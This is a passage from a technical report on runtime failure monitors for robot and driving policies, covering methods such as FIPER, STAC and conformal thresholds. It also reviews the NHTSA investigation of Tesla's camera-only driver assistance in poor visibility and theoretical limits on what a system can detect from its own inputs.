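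World models offer a related measure, called surprise. The model predicts the latent state *z* from its history *h*, then revises that prediction when the new observation *x* arrives. Surprise is the size of the revision:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\big\Vert\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\,\big]$$

Here *p* is the prediction, *q* is the revised estimate, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *p* and *q* are identical. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues found that surprise grew with the amount of noise they added to the sensors. Their simulated car therefore selects a combination of sensors that produces little surprise. They had to train it with random sensors missing, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself cause surprise. When sensors had faults such as glare, jitter or delay, the car kept more of its performance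 than the alternatives did, as long as at least one sensor still worked.

A car that ignores the sensor with the most surprising readings might ignore the only one that detects a child running into the road. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested corrupted sensor data but not unexpected road users, so their results don't measure this risk.

Any of these scores can be too weak at a single moment to justify an alarm. The cumulative sum, a method from the 1950s, adds up small excesses over time:

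$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

In this formula, *e* is the current error, *ν* its normal average, and *k* a small allowance. Suppose the normal error is 1.0, the allowance is 0.2, and the alarm sounds when the running total reaches 3. A fault that raises the error to 1.5 adds 0.3 per step and sets off the alarm after ten steps. A single error of 2.0 adds 0.8, which disappears over the next four normal steps. The method is therefore much better at detecting a slowly failing sensor than a sudden obstacle.

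### Monitoring the policy's own features and actions

An unusual input does not always cause a failure. A robot that has learned to pick up cups may still do so reliably on a new tablecloth. Some monitors for robot policies therefore track what the policy extracts from its input and which actions it plans.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, do both in a monitor called FIPER. To score observations, it uses random network distillation, which needs two networks. The first, *g*, has random weights and never learns anything. The second, *f*, learns to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful runs. The score is the remaining difference:

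$$s(o)=\lVert f(o)-g(o)\rVert$$

Since the first network's outputs are arbitrary, the second can reproduce them reliably only for inputs similar to those it was trained on. Römer and colleagues feed both networks with features from the policy's own image encoder. A new tablecloth therefore has little effect on the score if it hardly changes those features, and a few successful runs are enough for training. However, the monitor cannot detect anything the encoder leaves out, as the maze planner's encoder left out the block.

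The other clue is in the planned actions. Suppose a policy outputs chunks of 16 movements, carries out the first eight, and then plans again from a new image. The second half of the old chunk and the first half of the new one cover the same moments. In normal operation, the two plans should roughly agree.

Single plans can also differ harmlessly, because many policies choose at random between equally good routes, such as left or right around an obstacle. Agia's method, STAC, therefore samples many chunks at each planning step and compares the two distributions over the shared moments. It adds up the differences over the run:

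$$\eta_t=\sum_{i} D\big(\bar{\pi}_i,\ \tilde{\pi}_{i+1}\big)$$

The sum covers the planning steps so far, *π̄*<sub>i</sub> is the old plan for the shared moments, *π̃*<sub>i+1</sub> is the new one, and *D* is a statistical distance between them. Adding up the distances lets the monitor detect a robot that jitters slightly throughout the run.

Even this comparison can raise a false alarm. Before the robot reaches the obstacle, half of its sampled plans may go left and half right. Once it has committed to the left, they all go left. The distribution has changed a lot, although nothing is wrong. FIPER instead measures how scattered the plans are at one planning step. It divides the space of possible hand positions into cells, counts the share *p*<sub>c</sub> of sampled plans in each cell, and calculates the entropy for every movement in the chunk:

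$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

If half of the samples lie in a cell on the left and half in a cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If they are spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, it is 3 bits. Variance would be a poor alarm signal here, because it might well be greater in the first case, which is harmless, as the two cells are far apart.

Neither measure of the actions works when the policy is consistently wrong. When an arm stalls, or steadily puts an object in the wrong place, its plans are still tidy and agree from one step to the next. For these cases, Agia uses a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit. The model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is far too slow to prevent a collision but may be quick enough for an arm that has stopped moving.

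### Learning where to ask for help

The ambulance in the original example is an aliased input, so it would get past most of these detectors. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) explain that a novelty detector needs features that distinguish the odd case, and that an agent without those features can be confident and wrong. To address this problem, their 2018 study introduced a different kind of monitor, which learns a map of likely blind spots from someone who can perceive what the agent can't.

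Ramakrishnan and colleagues collect the information in two ways. An expert can watch the agent act and correct any unacceptable action, with silence counting as approval. Or the expert can perform the task while the agent records where it would have acted differently. Because of aliasing, the labels for one observation often conflict.

The researchers combine the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm. A majority vote would be a mistake, since a single unacceptable action is enough to make an observation a blind spot. The algorithm estimates how common blind spots are and how often each kind of label is misleading, uses these estimates to revise the classification of every observation, and repeats the process until the results settle.

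For example, suppose it estimates that one observation in ten is a blind spot, and that a blind spot produces an "unacceptable" label 30% of the time. Three "acceptable" labels then lower the probability of a blind spot from 10% to 3.7%, while one correction raises it to 100%. A difference from the expert's action is weaker evidence, because both actions may have been acceptable.

A classifier then extends the map to unlabelled observations. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. A car that cannot recognise ambulances may still detect a vehicle's size and colour, and learn that its mistakes tend to happen near large white vehicles. During operation, the agent asks for help when the map gives a high enough probability of a blind spot. The car still cannot tell an ambulance from a similar truck, so it has to ask about both.

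Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this in two simple video games, with software playing the expert. In their version of Flappy Bird, some pipes were copper, which the agent could not detect, and flying high near those was dangerous. An agent that never asked for help averaged −316 points, and one that always asked averaged about 13. An agent that used a map learned from corrections to decide when to ask scored −125 and asked 14% of the time.

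A map learned from demonstrations, with each disagreement checked by the expert afterwards, did worse than no map. With an expert who objected only to costly mistakes, the agent asked only 5% of the time and scored −373. The expert had flown low near copper pipes, so the demonstrations contained no labels from the dangerous region above. The 2020 study found that imperfect demonstrations could help, because they produced a wider variety of labels.

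The method is hard to use for rare dangers because the map can learn only from situations where the expert was present, or from similar ones. If nobody was watching when the car met an ambulance, the training data contain no correction. The method's advantage over the other detectors is that it can mark an entirely ordinary observation as dangerous.

### Setting the alarm threshold from a few good runs

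A monitor that produces a score also needs an alarm threshold. The rice-pouring filter described earlier set its threshold by conformal calibration on recorded spills, to limit how many spills it missed. Monitors for robot policies often apply the same method to successful runs instead, to limit false alarms.

The simplest version starts with *M* successful runs and records the highest score in each. If the designers accept a false alarm in at most a share *δ* of successful runs, they sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

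$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose ten successful runs had highest scores of 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.6. For a false-alarm rate of at most 20%, the position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, so the alarm sounds above 3.1.

If an eleventh successful run comes from the same distribution as the first ten, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. Two of those places are above the ninth-lowest of the original scores, so the probability of exceeding that score is 2/11, or about 18%.

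For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the position is 10 and the threshold is 3.6. For 5%, the position is 11, but there are only ten scores. Ten runs therefore cannot guarantee a rate below 1/11, or about 9%, unless the alarm never sounds. Agia calibrated a real-robot monitor at the 95th percentile of ten runs, so by this reasoning the guaranteed rate could be 9% at best, rather than 5%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all the sets of ten runs that the engineers might have recorded, so a particular set may give a higher false-alarm rate. When the threshold is the highest of ten scores, there is about an 11% chance that the true rate is above 20%.

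A single fixed threshold can work poorly because scores tend to change over a run. In FIPER they were often lowest at the start, so a threshold high enough for the later stages would miss early problems. Römer and colleagues therefore also try thresholds set at the average score for each moment plus a margin. *FailureSpot* (2026), a monitor for vision-language-action models, uses a similar moving threshold.

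The guarantee on false alarms does not limit the number of missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The method learns only from successful runs, which don't show how high the scores go when the robot fails.

Calibration assumes that a new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and this assumption fails when conditions shift. Suppose a change of lighting raises every score in the example by 0.8 without affecting the robot's success. Six of the ten runs would exceed the threshold of 3.1, so the false-alarm rate would be around 60% instead of 20%. A shift that lowered the scores would cause fewer alarms, and failures could go undetected. This is a problem for the whole approach, because shifted conditions are the reason for having a monitor.

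### What current monitors detect

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, calibrating it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Most test runs involved changes such as blocks of a different size or a rope in a different starting position. The table shows the average alarm time for detected failures, as a share of the longest permitted run.

| Task | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Time of alarm |
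|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 100% | 7% | 27% |

The monitor detected 91% of failures on average, typically less than a third of the way through the permitted time. But it also raised a false alarm in 35% of successful runs, although the researchers had set the permitted rate between 1% and 10%. This was partly because this version used a threshold that treats each moment separately, which gives no guarantee for the whole run. With the two kinds of threshold that do give one, false alarms fell to 13–16%, but detection also fell, to 59–72%, and the alarms came almost halfway through. The false-alarm rate was still above the permitted level, presumably because many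 successful runs took place under changed conditions.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the planned actions are scattered. When Römer and colleagues let either sign trigger the alarm, with the same kind of threshold, the monitor detected every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. For a robot that could injure someone, they suggest combining this more sensitive rule with a stricter threshold. That combination detected 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successful runs.

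Agia's results show why unfamiliarity alone is a poor alarm signal. In a simulated task where two robots had to close a box, changing the box's size cut the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. Detectors that compared image features with those from normal runs raised an alarm in every run with a changed box, including the successful ones. STAC detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs across normal and changed boxes.

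When the changes mainly caused the robots to stall or drift, STAC detected only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also increased the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The alarms came after 9.6 seconds on average. Agia describes this as detecting failures while they happen rather than predicting them.

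Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC on the recordings of the T-shaped block, but Römer and colleagues obtained 71% on the same recordings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. Agia adds up the scores over the whole run, while Römer and colleagues added them up over a recent window. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so their running totals have more time to grow. Römer and colleagues found that running totals did increase accuracy, but mainly by flagging long runs late. Some of STAC's higher accuracy in Agia's test therefore probably reflects the length of the failed runs rather than early signs of trouble.

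The timing of an alarm can be hard to interpret. If a run eventually fails, an alarm in its first second usually counts as correct and very early, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. For *FailureSpot*, researchers went through recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing the object or standing idle. They could then compare each alarm with that moment.

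A monitor can give more warning if it evaluates an action before the robot carries it out. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) first trains a detector to recognise from images when a run is going wrong. A second network uses the current image features and the proposed action chunk to predict the features that would follow, and the same detector then assesses them. The monitor raises an alarm if the detector rates either the current or the predicted features as too risky. This should help when a robot's hand is in a good position but its next movement would knock over a glass.

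In simulated tests with the model OpenVLA, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 77%, slightly below FIPER's 81%. But its alarms came earlier, on average 33% of the way through a failed run compared with 81% for FIPER, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. ReAP needs recordings of failures for training, and not needing them is one of the main attractions of this approach.

False alarms are also easy to underestimate when researchers report how well a score separates good moments from bad ones. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a simple classifier on the policy's internal activations to recognise the steps just before a failure.

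The classifier's AUROC was 0.972. This is the probability that it scores a step just before a failure above a normal step, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Measuring how much the policy's actions disagreed when the image was changed slightly gave an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. But when the warning threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with a clear image, the classifier still gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings in each of those runs.

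A threshold that flags 5% of steps flags about 15 in a run of 300, so even a good classifier can interrupt nearly every run. This is why the conformal method above uses the highest score in each run. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the policy also failed in 43% of runs with a clear image. However, Mahato and Ren trained and tested the classifier on the same tasks and starting positions, so its AUROC could be lower in new situations. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it.

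### Calibrating for conditions that may change

One way to handle shifting conditions is to include some of them in the calibration. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) do this in *SAFECAST*, which builds on SAFE, an existing monitor that estimates the risk of failure from a policy's internal activations. They rerun the policy with extra objects on the table or a reworded instruction, and add these runs to the data used to train the monitor and set its threshold.

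They tested the result on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, and averaged it over nine threshold settings. For the policy π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81. For π0, it rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that flagged every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. Such a monitor would be useless in practice, and F1 doesn't directly count successful runs in which a monitor correctly stays silent. Still, the low score for π0 suggests that the tested monitor missed many failures at some settings.

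The argument for runtime monitoring starts from the claim that designers cannot list every condition in advance, but this remedy still requires them to choose which conditions to add. If they think of clutter and rewording but not of a vibrating camera, the calibration may not hold when the camera vibrates. Their list is still easier to write than the one a planner needs, because they have to guess how conditions might change but don't have to work out what the robot should do in each case.

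## The case for giving the system a wider or faster view

A monitor can warn that a camera image has become unreliable, but it can't show what is in the road. On the fourth view, engineers should supply the missing information by adding a sensor, moving one to a better position, providing more recent images, or letting the system move to where it can see more.

Some results already described support giving the system a wider or faster view. Infrared and touch sensors helped in the wax and rice experiments, and among the repairs for slow robot models, the one that used the newest image worked best with long delays.

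### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | What it measures | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction | Darkness, glare, fog, dust, a dirty lens |
| Radar | Distance, and speed towards or away from the sensor | When the task needs fine detail, such as telling a stopped car from a roadside sign |
| Lidar | Distance, in fine detail | Fog, heavy rain, dust, very dark or mirror-like surfaces |
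| Thermal infrared | Heat radiated by surfaces | Backgrounds as warm as the object, or glass in the way |
| Touch | Force at the point of contact | Before contact |

Fog impairs both cameras and lidar because its droplets, which are much larger than the wavelength of light, scatter the light these sensors rely on. Car radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog and dust with little loss.

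Those long waves also make radar's picture coarse. The narrowest beam that an antenna of width *D* can form at wavelength *λ* has an angle, in radians, of roughly

$$\theta \approx \frac{\lambda}{D}$$

At 100 metres, the beam from a radar with a 10-centimetre antenna is about 4 metres wide, which is wider than a typical lane. The radar can therefore detect something ahead without showing which lane it is in. It also measures speed only along the beam, so a person walking straight across the road gives nearly the same speed reading as a lamp post.

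None of these sensors reliably detects objects through a parked SUV, so adding a second sensor of any type next to the first would leave the same blind spot.

Adding a sensor can also slow the system down. In the production driving computer described earlier, lidar scans arrive less often than camera frames, so software that waits for a fresh reading from both can update only as often as the lidar does. A designer has to weigh the wider view against the extra stopping distance.

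### The dispute over driving with cameras alone

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar. Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021.

The main argument for several sensors is that independent ones rarely fail together. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each miss a stopped car in 1% of encounters. If their misses are independent, both miss the car in only 0.01% of encounters.

But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the second sensor is a lidar, 1% of encounters happen in fog, and in fog each sensor misses half of the stopped cars. If each still misses 1% overall, both miss the same car in about 0.25% of encounters, 25 times as often as if their misses were independent. Replacing the lidar with a radar that fog doesn't affect would bring the figure back to 0.01%. This is a reason to add sensors with different weaknesses, rather than more sensors of any kind.

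Tesla replies that conflicting sensors confuse the system. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not, the car needs a rule for which reading to use. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses few obstacles, but it also brakes for false alarms from both. A car that brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle has few false alarms but misses nearly 2% of obstacles in the independent case.

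A belief update like the one for the parked van can resolve a disagreement between sensors, but only if the system knows how reliable each sensor is at that moment. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an obstacle. The radar reports an obstacle 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. In clear weather, the camera reports an empty road 1% of the time when there is an obstacle and 99% of the time when there isn't. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera reports an empty road, the probability of an obstacle is about 0.2%, and the car should probably keep going. In glare, the camera might report an empty road 60% of the time even when there is an obstacle. The same two reports then give a probability of about 10%.

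Conflicting radar and camera readings are a problem for a system that can't tell when its camera is impaired. Removing the radar ends the conflict, but the camera's reading of an empty road is still just as unreliable in glare.

Tesla also argues that data can close the gap. In a post quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the company said that every 3.5 minutes its global fleet drives half a million miles, about what one person might drive in 50 years, and concluded that its system can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. This is a good argument about unfamiliar inputs, since a fleet of that size will meet plenty of odd vehicles and road layouts, but it is much weaker for aliased ones, such as an image in which glare has saturated the part where a car should be.

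The company addresses glare with better image processing. In an April 2025 earnings call, it said a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation glare causes. This presumably means the network receives the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, which could recover detail that the processing had discarded. But it can't recover light that dust has blocked, or differences in brightness above the sensor's maximum.

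Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, seems to have conceded part of the case for radar. According to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, he acknowledged in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no available radar was good enough. If that was his reason for leaving radar out, it could cease to apply as radar improves.

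### The US investigation of Tesla

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. This software is a runtime monitor, with the driver as the fallback.

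NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crash reports. By the time it closed the first phase on March 18, 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The closing notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes a system that did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

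A late alert is of little use. At 65 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 60 metres to stop. If the driver takes two seconds to respond, the car covers another 58 metres before braking. To stop for a stationary vehicle, the driver needs the alert at least four seconds before the car would reach it.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to the regulator seven months later and began developing an update to the warning system the day after the report. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This implies that the other six would probably have happened anyway. The analysis concerns the warning system, so it doesn't show whether photon counting would have helped.

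NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on the same day that it closed the first phase. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). The new phase covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In its opening notice, NHTSA raises concerns about both the original and updated warning systems, and investigators plan to examine six more recent incidents.

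The defect NHTSA is formally investigating is the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, not the lack of radar. A camera-only car that noticed the fog and slowed down, or warned its driver in time, might not have this defect. But the removal of radar is part of the background. In its letter of July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The title is suggestive, but the letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

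In one of the letter's 24 requests, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. In another, it asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what the company gave up in return. This trade-off is the threshold problem from the previous section, though NHTSA has not established that it explains the crashes.

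Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the details of each crash. Public reports up to the end of November 2026 showed neither a recall nor a closure of the investigation.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), one earlier response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. The Washington Post sued for access to Tesla's crash narratives and software versions, but a federal judge ruled that they are confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

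Some Tesla vehicles no longer have a driver to warn. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

### What nine crashes can show

Nine crashes are enough to prove that the fault exists, because the strict definition of a blind spot requires only one unacceptable outcome. The investigators found the same pattern repeatedly in ordinary conditions.

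The nine crashes do not show how dangerous FSD is in poor visibility. That depends on how many miles it drove in such conditions. The rate would be one crash per million miles if it drove 9 million, but one per 100 million if it drove 900 million. The figure of 3.2 million vehicles cannot replace the mileage, because it includes every car that has ever had FSD activated, even if the owner rarely used it or drove only in clear weather.

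NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode from July 2024 onward. These figures would help, but they would not separate fog and glare from clear weather, and they would start after the fatal crash. Even a complete answer would therefore not give the crash rate in poor visibility.

The count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints from the public, so the investigators depend heavily on company and media reports. Even if the count and mileage were known exactly, and crashes occurred at random at a steady rate, a count of nine could plausibly come from an expected number between 4 and 17.

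It is also impossible to tell from the nine crashes alone whether radar would have prevented them. It is plausible, because radar can detect objects like the vehicles that FSD lost or never detected, even through dust. But a coarse radar can also confuse a stopped vehicle with roadside clutter. Settling the question would require comparing similar cars with and without radar in the same conditions, and counting false braking as well as crashes.

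### Moving and looking to find out

A system can sometimes get the missing information without new hardware by moving or redirecting its sensors, which is called active perception. A driver does the same thing when they edge forward at a junction to see past a parked van.

A little geometry shows how much this can help. Suppose a child stands in front of a parked van, *s* metres beyond its front corner and *d* metres in from its outer side. A car approaches from behind the van, with its camera *y* metres out from the van's side. The child comes into view when the camera's distance *L* from the corner, measured along the road, falls to

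$$L = \frac{s\,y}{d}$$

If the child is one metre beyond the corner and half a metre in, a camera 1.5 metres out from the van can see the child from 3 metres before the corner. At 2.5 metres out, it can see the child from 5 metres before the corner. Moving over therefore lets the car see the child sooner, in addition to providing the extra clearance described earlier.

Often a system lacks the resources to look everywhere, so it has to choose where to look. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, simulated a robot carrying a sensitive chemical through a space where two obstacles wander at random. A separate monitor has to predict whether the robot will fail within the next *k* steps, either by colliding or by visiting its two destinations in the wrong order. Ten sensors each cover a small area, and the monitor can query only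 one at a time. A sensor misses what is there 15% of the time.

The monitor learns to choose its queries by minimising

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K} H(W_t \mid Y_{0:t}) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[C(\sigma_{t-1},\sigma_t)\big]$$

*W* is 1 if a failure is coming within *k* steps and 0 otherwise, *Y* is the record of queries and answers, and *H* is the entropy defined earlier. *C* is the cost of keeping or switching sensors, *σ* is the chosen query, and *α* sets how much cost matters. The first term measures only uncertainty about danger, so the monitor gains nothing by finding out which of two equally safe places the robot is in.

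The table compares it with random queries and with a monitor that always knows the true state. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Steps ahead | Random queries | Learned queries | True state known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

Across the distances Udupa and Fu tested, the learned queries closed 69–75% of the gap between random queries and perfect knowledge, at a slightly lower cost than random ones. However, random querying is a weak baseline, and a sensible fixed schedule might have done nearly as well. The monitor also had an accurate model of how the robot and the obstacles move, which no car has for pedestrians.

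The last column shows a limit on what any sensor can provide. Perfect knowledge of the present would remove most of the learned monitor's error one step ahead. At fifteen steps, about 80% of the error would remain, because it comes from movements that have not happened yet.

### Late reactions to visible hazards

The case for a wider view assumes that the policy would have acted correctly with the right information. The Uber test car did not, even though its radar had registered the pedestrian in time for it to stop. A set of simulations suggests that learned policies can have a similar problem.

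*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models in five kinds of dangerous situation, such as a parked vehicle pulling out or a car coming the wrong way. The models completed only 22–37% of the scenarios without an infraction. TransFuser, which combines camera images with lidar, completed 31%.

In the wrong-way case, the oncoming car was visible in the images well before the collision. The policy kept its steering almost straight and its throttle slightly open, then braked fully in the last frame the researchers examined, when it was too late. In another case, the policy held the throttle at or near maximum while a vehicle turned across the car's path, and swerved only at the last moment.

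The researchers used software to estimate which parts of the image influenced the policy. In the wrong-way case, these parts were spread over the road, the buildings and the approaching car. The researchers then used a vision-language model to diagnose the fault, generated new scenarios that targeted it, and retrained the policy on them. Average success rose to 86–93%.

This retraining is the strongest evidence that the information was already in the input, because the policies improved so much with the same kinds of input. By the definition used here, most of these failures were not blind spots, although they might look the same in a crash report.

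The exact gain is less certain. Do and colleagues tested all the models on a pool of scenarios from their own method and two rival ones, so the retrained policies may have had an advantage on the scenarios most like those they were trained on. Retraining with the rival methods raised average success to between 42% and 70%. The measure also doesn't count needless braking on ordinary roads, though braking more readily is an easy way for a policy to become safer in dangerous scenarios.

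The simulations don't show how often real crashes have this cause. In the additional Tesla crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, which suggests a failure earlier in the process, where another sensor might well help. Before adding one, an engineer could retrain the policy with the same inputs on the kind of case it got wrong, then test it on new examples. If the policy improves as much as these models did, it probably needed that training more than a new sensor.

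## Can a system tell from its own inputs that it is blind?

A runtime monitor is attractive partly because it works from data the system already receives and needs no new hardware. However good the monitor is, those data are not always enough to detect a blind spot, so engineers may need to change the sensors as well as decide what happens after an alarm.

### Identical observations

Two identical cars reach the bend described earlier, one on damp tarmac and the other on clear ice. Their cameras record the same images, so both cars steer the same way and their next images also match, until something differs, such as a wheel slipping. Until then, every number inside one car equals the corresponding number inside the other. A monitor calculates its score from those numbers, so it must give both cars the same score.

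*The Agent Knew* (2026) proves as a lemma that, until the decisive fact becomes visible, any monitor of an agent's inputs or internal activations has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The proof does not depend on how the monitor works, so a larger network or more training data would not help.

Often the two situations do differ a little. For any detector,

$$\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{danger}) \le \Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no danger}) + \delta$$

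where *δ* is the total variation distance between the two situations, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of observations. It is 0 if the observations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The camera that looked for movement under a parked van registered some 60% of the time with a person there and 5% of the time without, so for one look *δ* is 0.55. After three independent looks at a person who stays put, it is 0.79, and an alarm on any movement catches 94% of hidden people with 14% false alarms. On the icy bend *δ* stays at zero however many images the car collects.

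*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that a similar limit applies to any rule for permitting an action, even if the system tests its surroundings in the most informative way available. If the rule may permit the action at most 2% of the time when the action is dangerous, it can permit it at most 2% plus *δ* of the time when the action is safe. Testing raises *δ* only where the two situations respond differently. For example, braking lightly can distinguish ice from damp tarmac, but moving an ordinary camera won't show whether a stove is hot.

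The missing fact has to come from outside the system's current inputs. Another sensor can supply it, if the designers chose the right one beforehand. The outcome of an action can also reveal it, though perhaps only after the harm has occurred. A person can help if they perceive what the system doesn't and respond in time. *The Agent Knew* concludes that a check on dangerous actions needs a second channel that fetches the decisive fact before the agent acts.

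Detecting that a view is blocked is easier than detecting what is behind the obstacle. A car can work out from its map and sensors that an SUV hides part of the road, as the set-based planner did, but not whether a child is there. On the icy bend, the system can't even detect that it is missing information unless its designers have built in the fact that its images don't show grip.

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) explain that when a monitor checks software as it runs, its verdict may be inconclusive, because it observes only part of the system and only the run so far. A detector that outputs a single unfamiliarity score can't report that its evidence is inconclusive, so a low score can mean either that there is no danger or that the danger doesn't show in its inputs. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft landing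 near ground vehicles. The monitor receives the vehicles' perceived positions, and if these differ from the true positions, even what the paper defines as an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk.

### Nine faults on a lunar lander

Many faults leave some trace, and *OOD-RL-Bench* measures how much of it common detectors pick up. Mittag and colleagues used a simulated moon lander. Its policy receives eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn and whether each leg touches the ground) and chooses among four engine commands. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested each of nine faults in 20 further runs of up to 500 steps, introducing the fault a third of the way through.

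They compared each score after the fault began with the score at the same step of a fault-free run. The Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar stretches of flight diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.90 when they compared late moments with early ones. It reached 0.81 even on runs with no fault, because its score tends to rise towards the end of any flight. When they compared scores matched by step, its average AUROC fell to 0.54.

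The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The third column gives the share of normal moments that detector flags when set to catch 95% of faulty ones; random guessing would flag about 95%. The last column gives the average number of steps to an alarm at the detector's own threshold, counting a run without an alarm as 334 steps, the maximum.

| Fault | AUROC | Normal moments flagged | Steps to alarm |
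|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings that jump to a new range | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Engine command that sticks | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45 |
| Movements larger than normal | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297 |
| The same, growing gradually | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 84.6% | 323 |
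| Larger movements only with the main engine | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334 |

The detectors recognise damaged readings almost perfectly, but the best of them is only somewhat better than guessing at recognising delayed readings. For these, it usually raises an alarm at the very end of the run or not at all.

An alarm can be slow simply because its threshold is cautious. The detector in the "movements larger than normal" row separates faulty from normal moments well, but its alarm sounds only when a score exceeds every score in a held-out set of normal data. Lowering that threshold would trigger the alarm sooner, with a moderate increase in false alarms. With delayed readings, a threshold low enough to catch most faulty moments would also flag most normal ones. One other detector sounded after an average delay of 73 steps, but its AUROC was 0.533, so those early alarms were probably close to chance.

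Averaged over all nine faults, the detectors rank as follows.

| Detector | AUROC | Normal moments flagged | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the closest prediction | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
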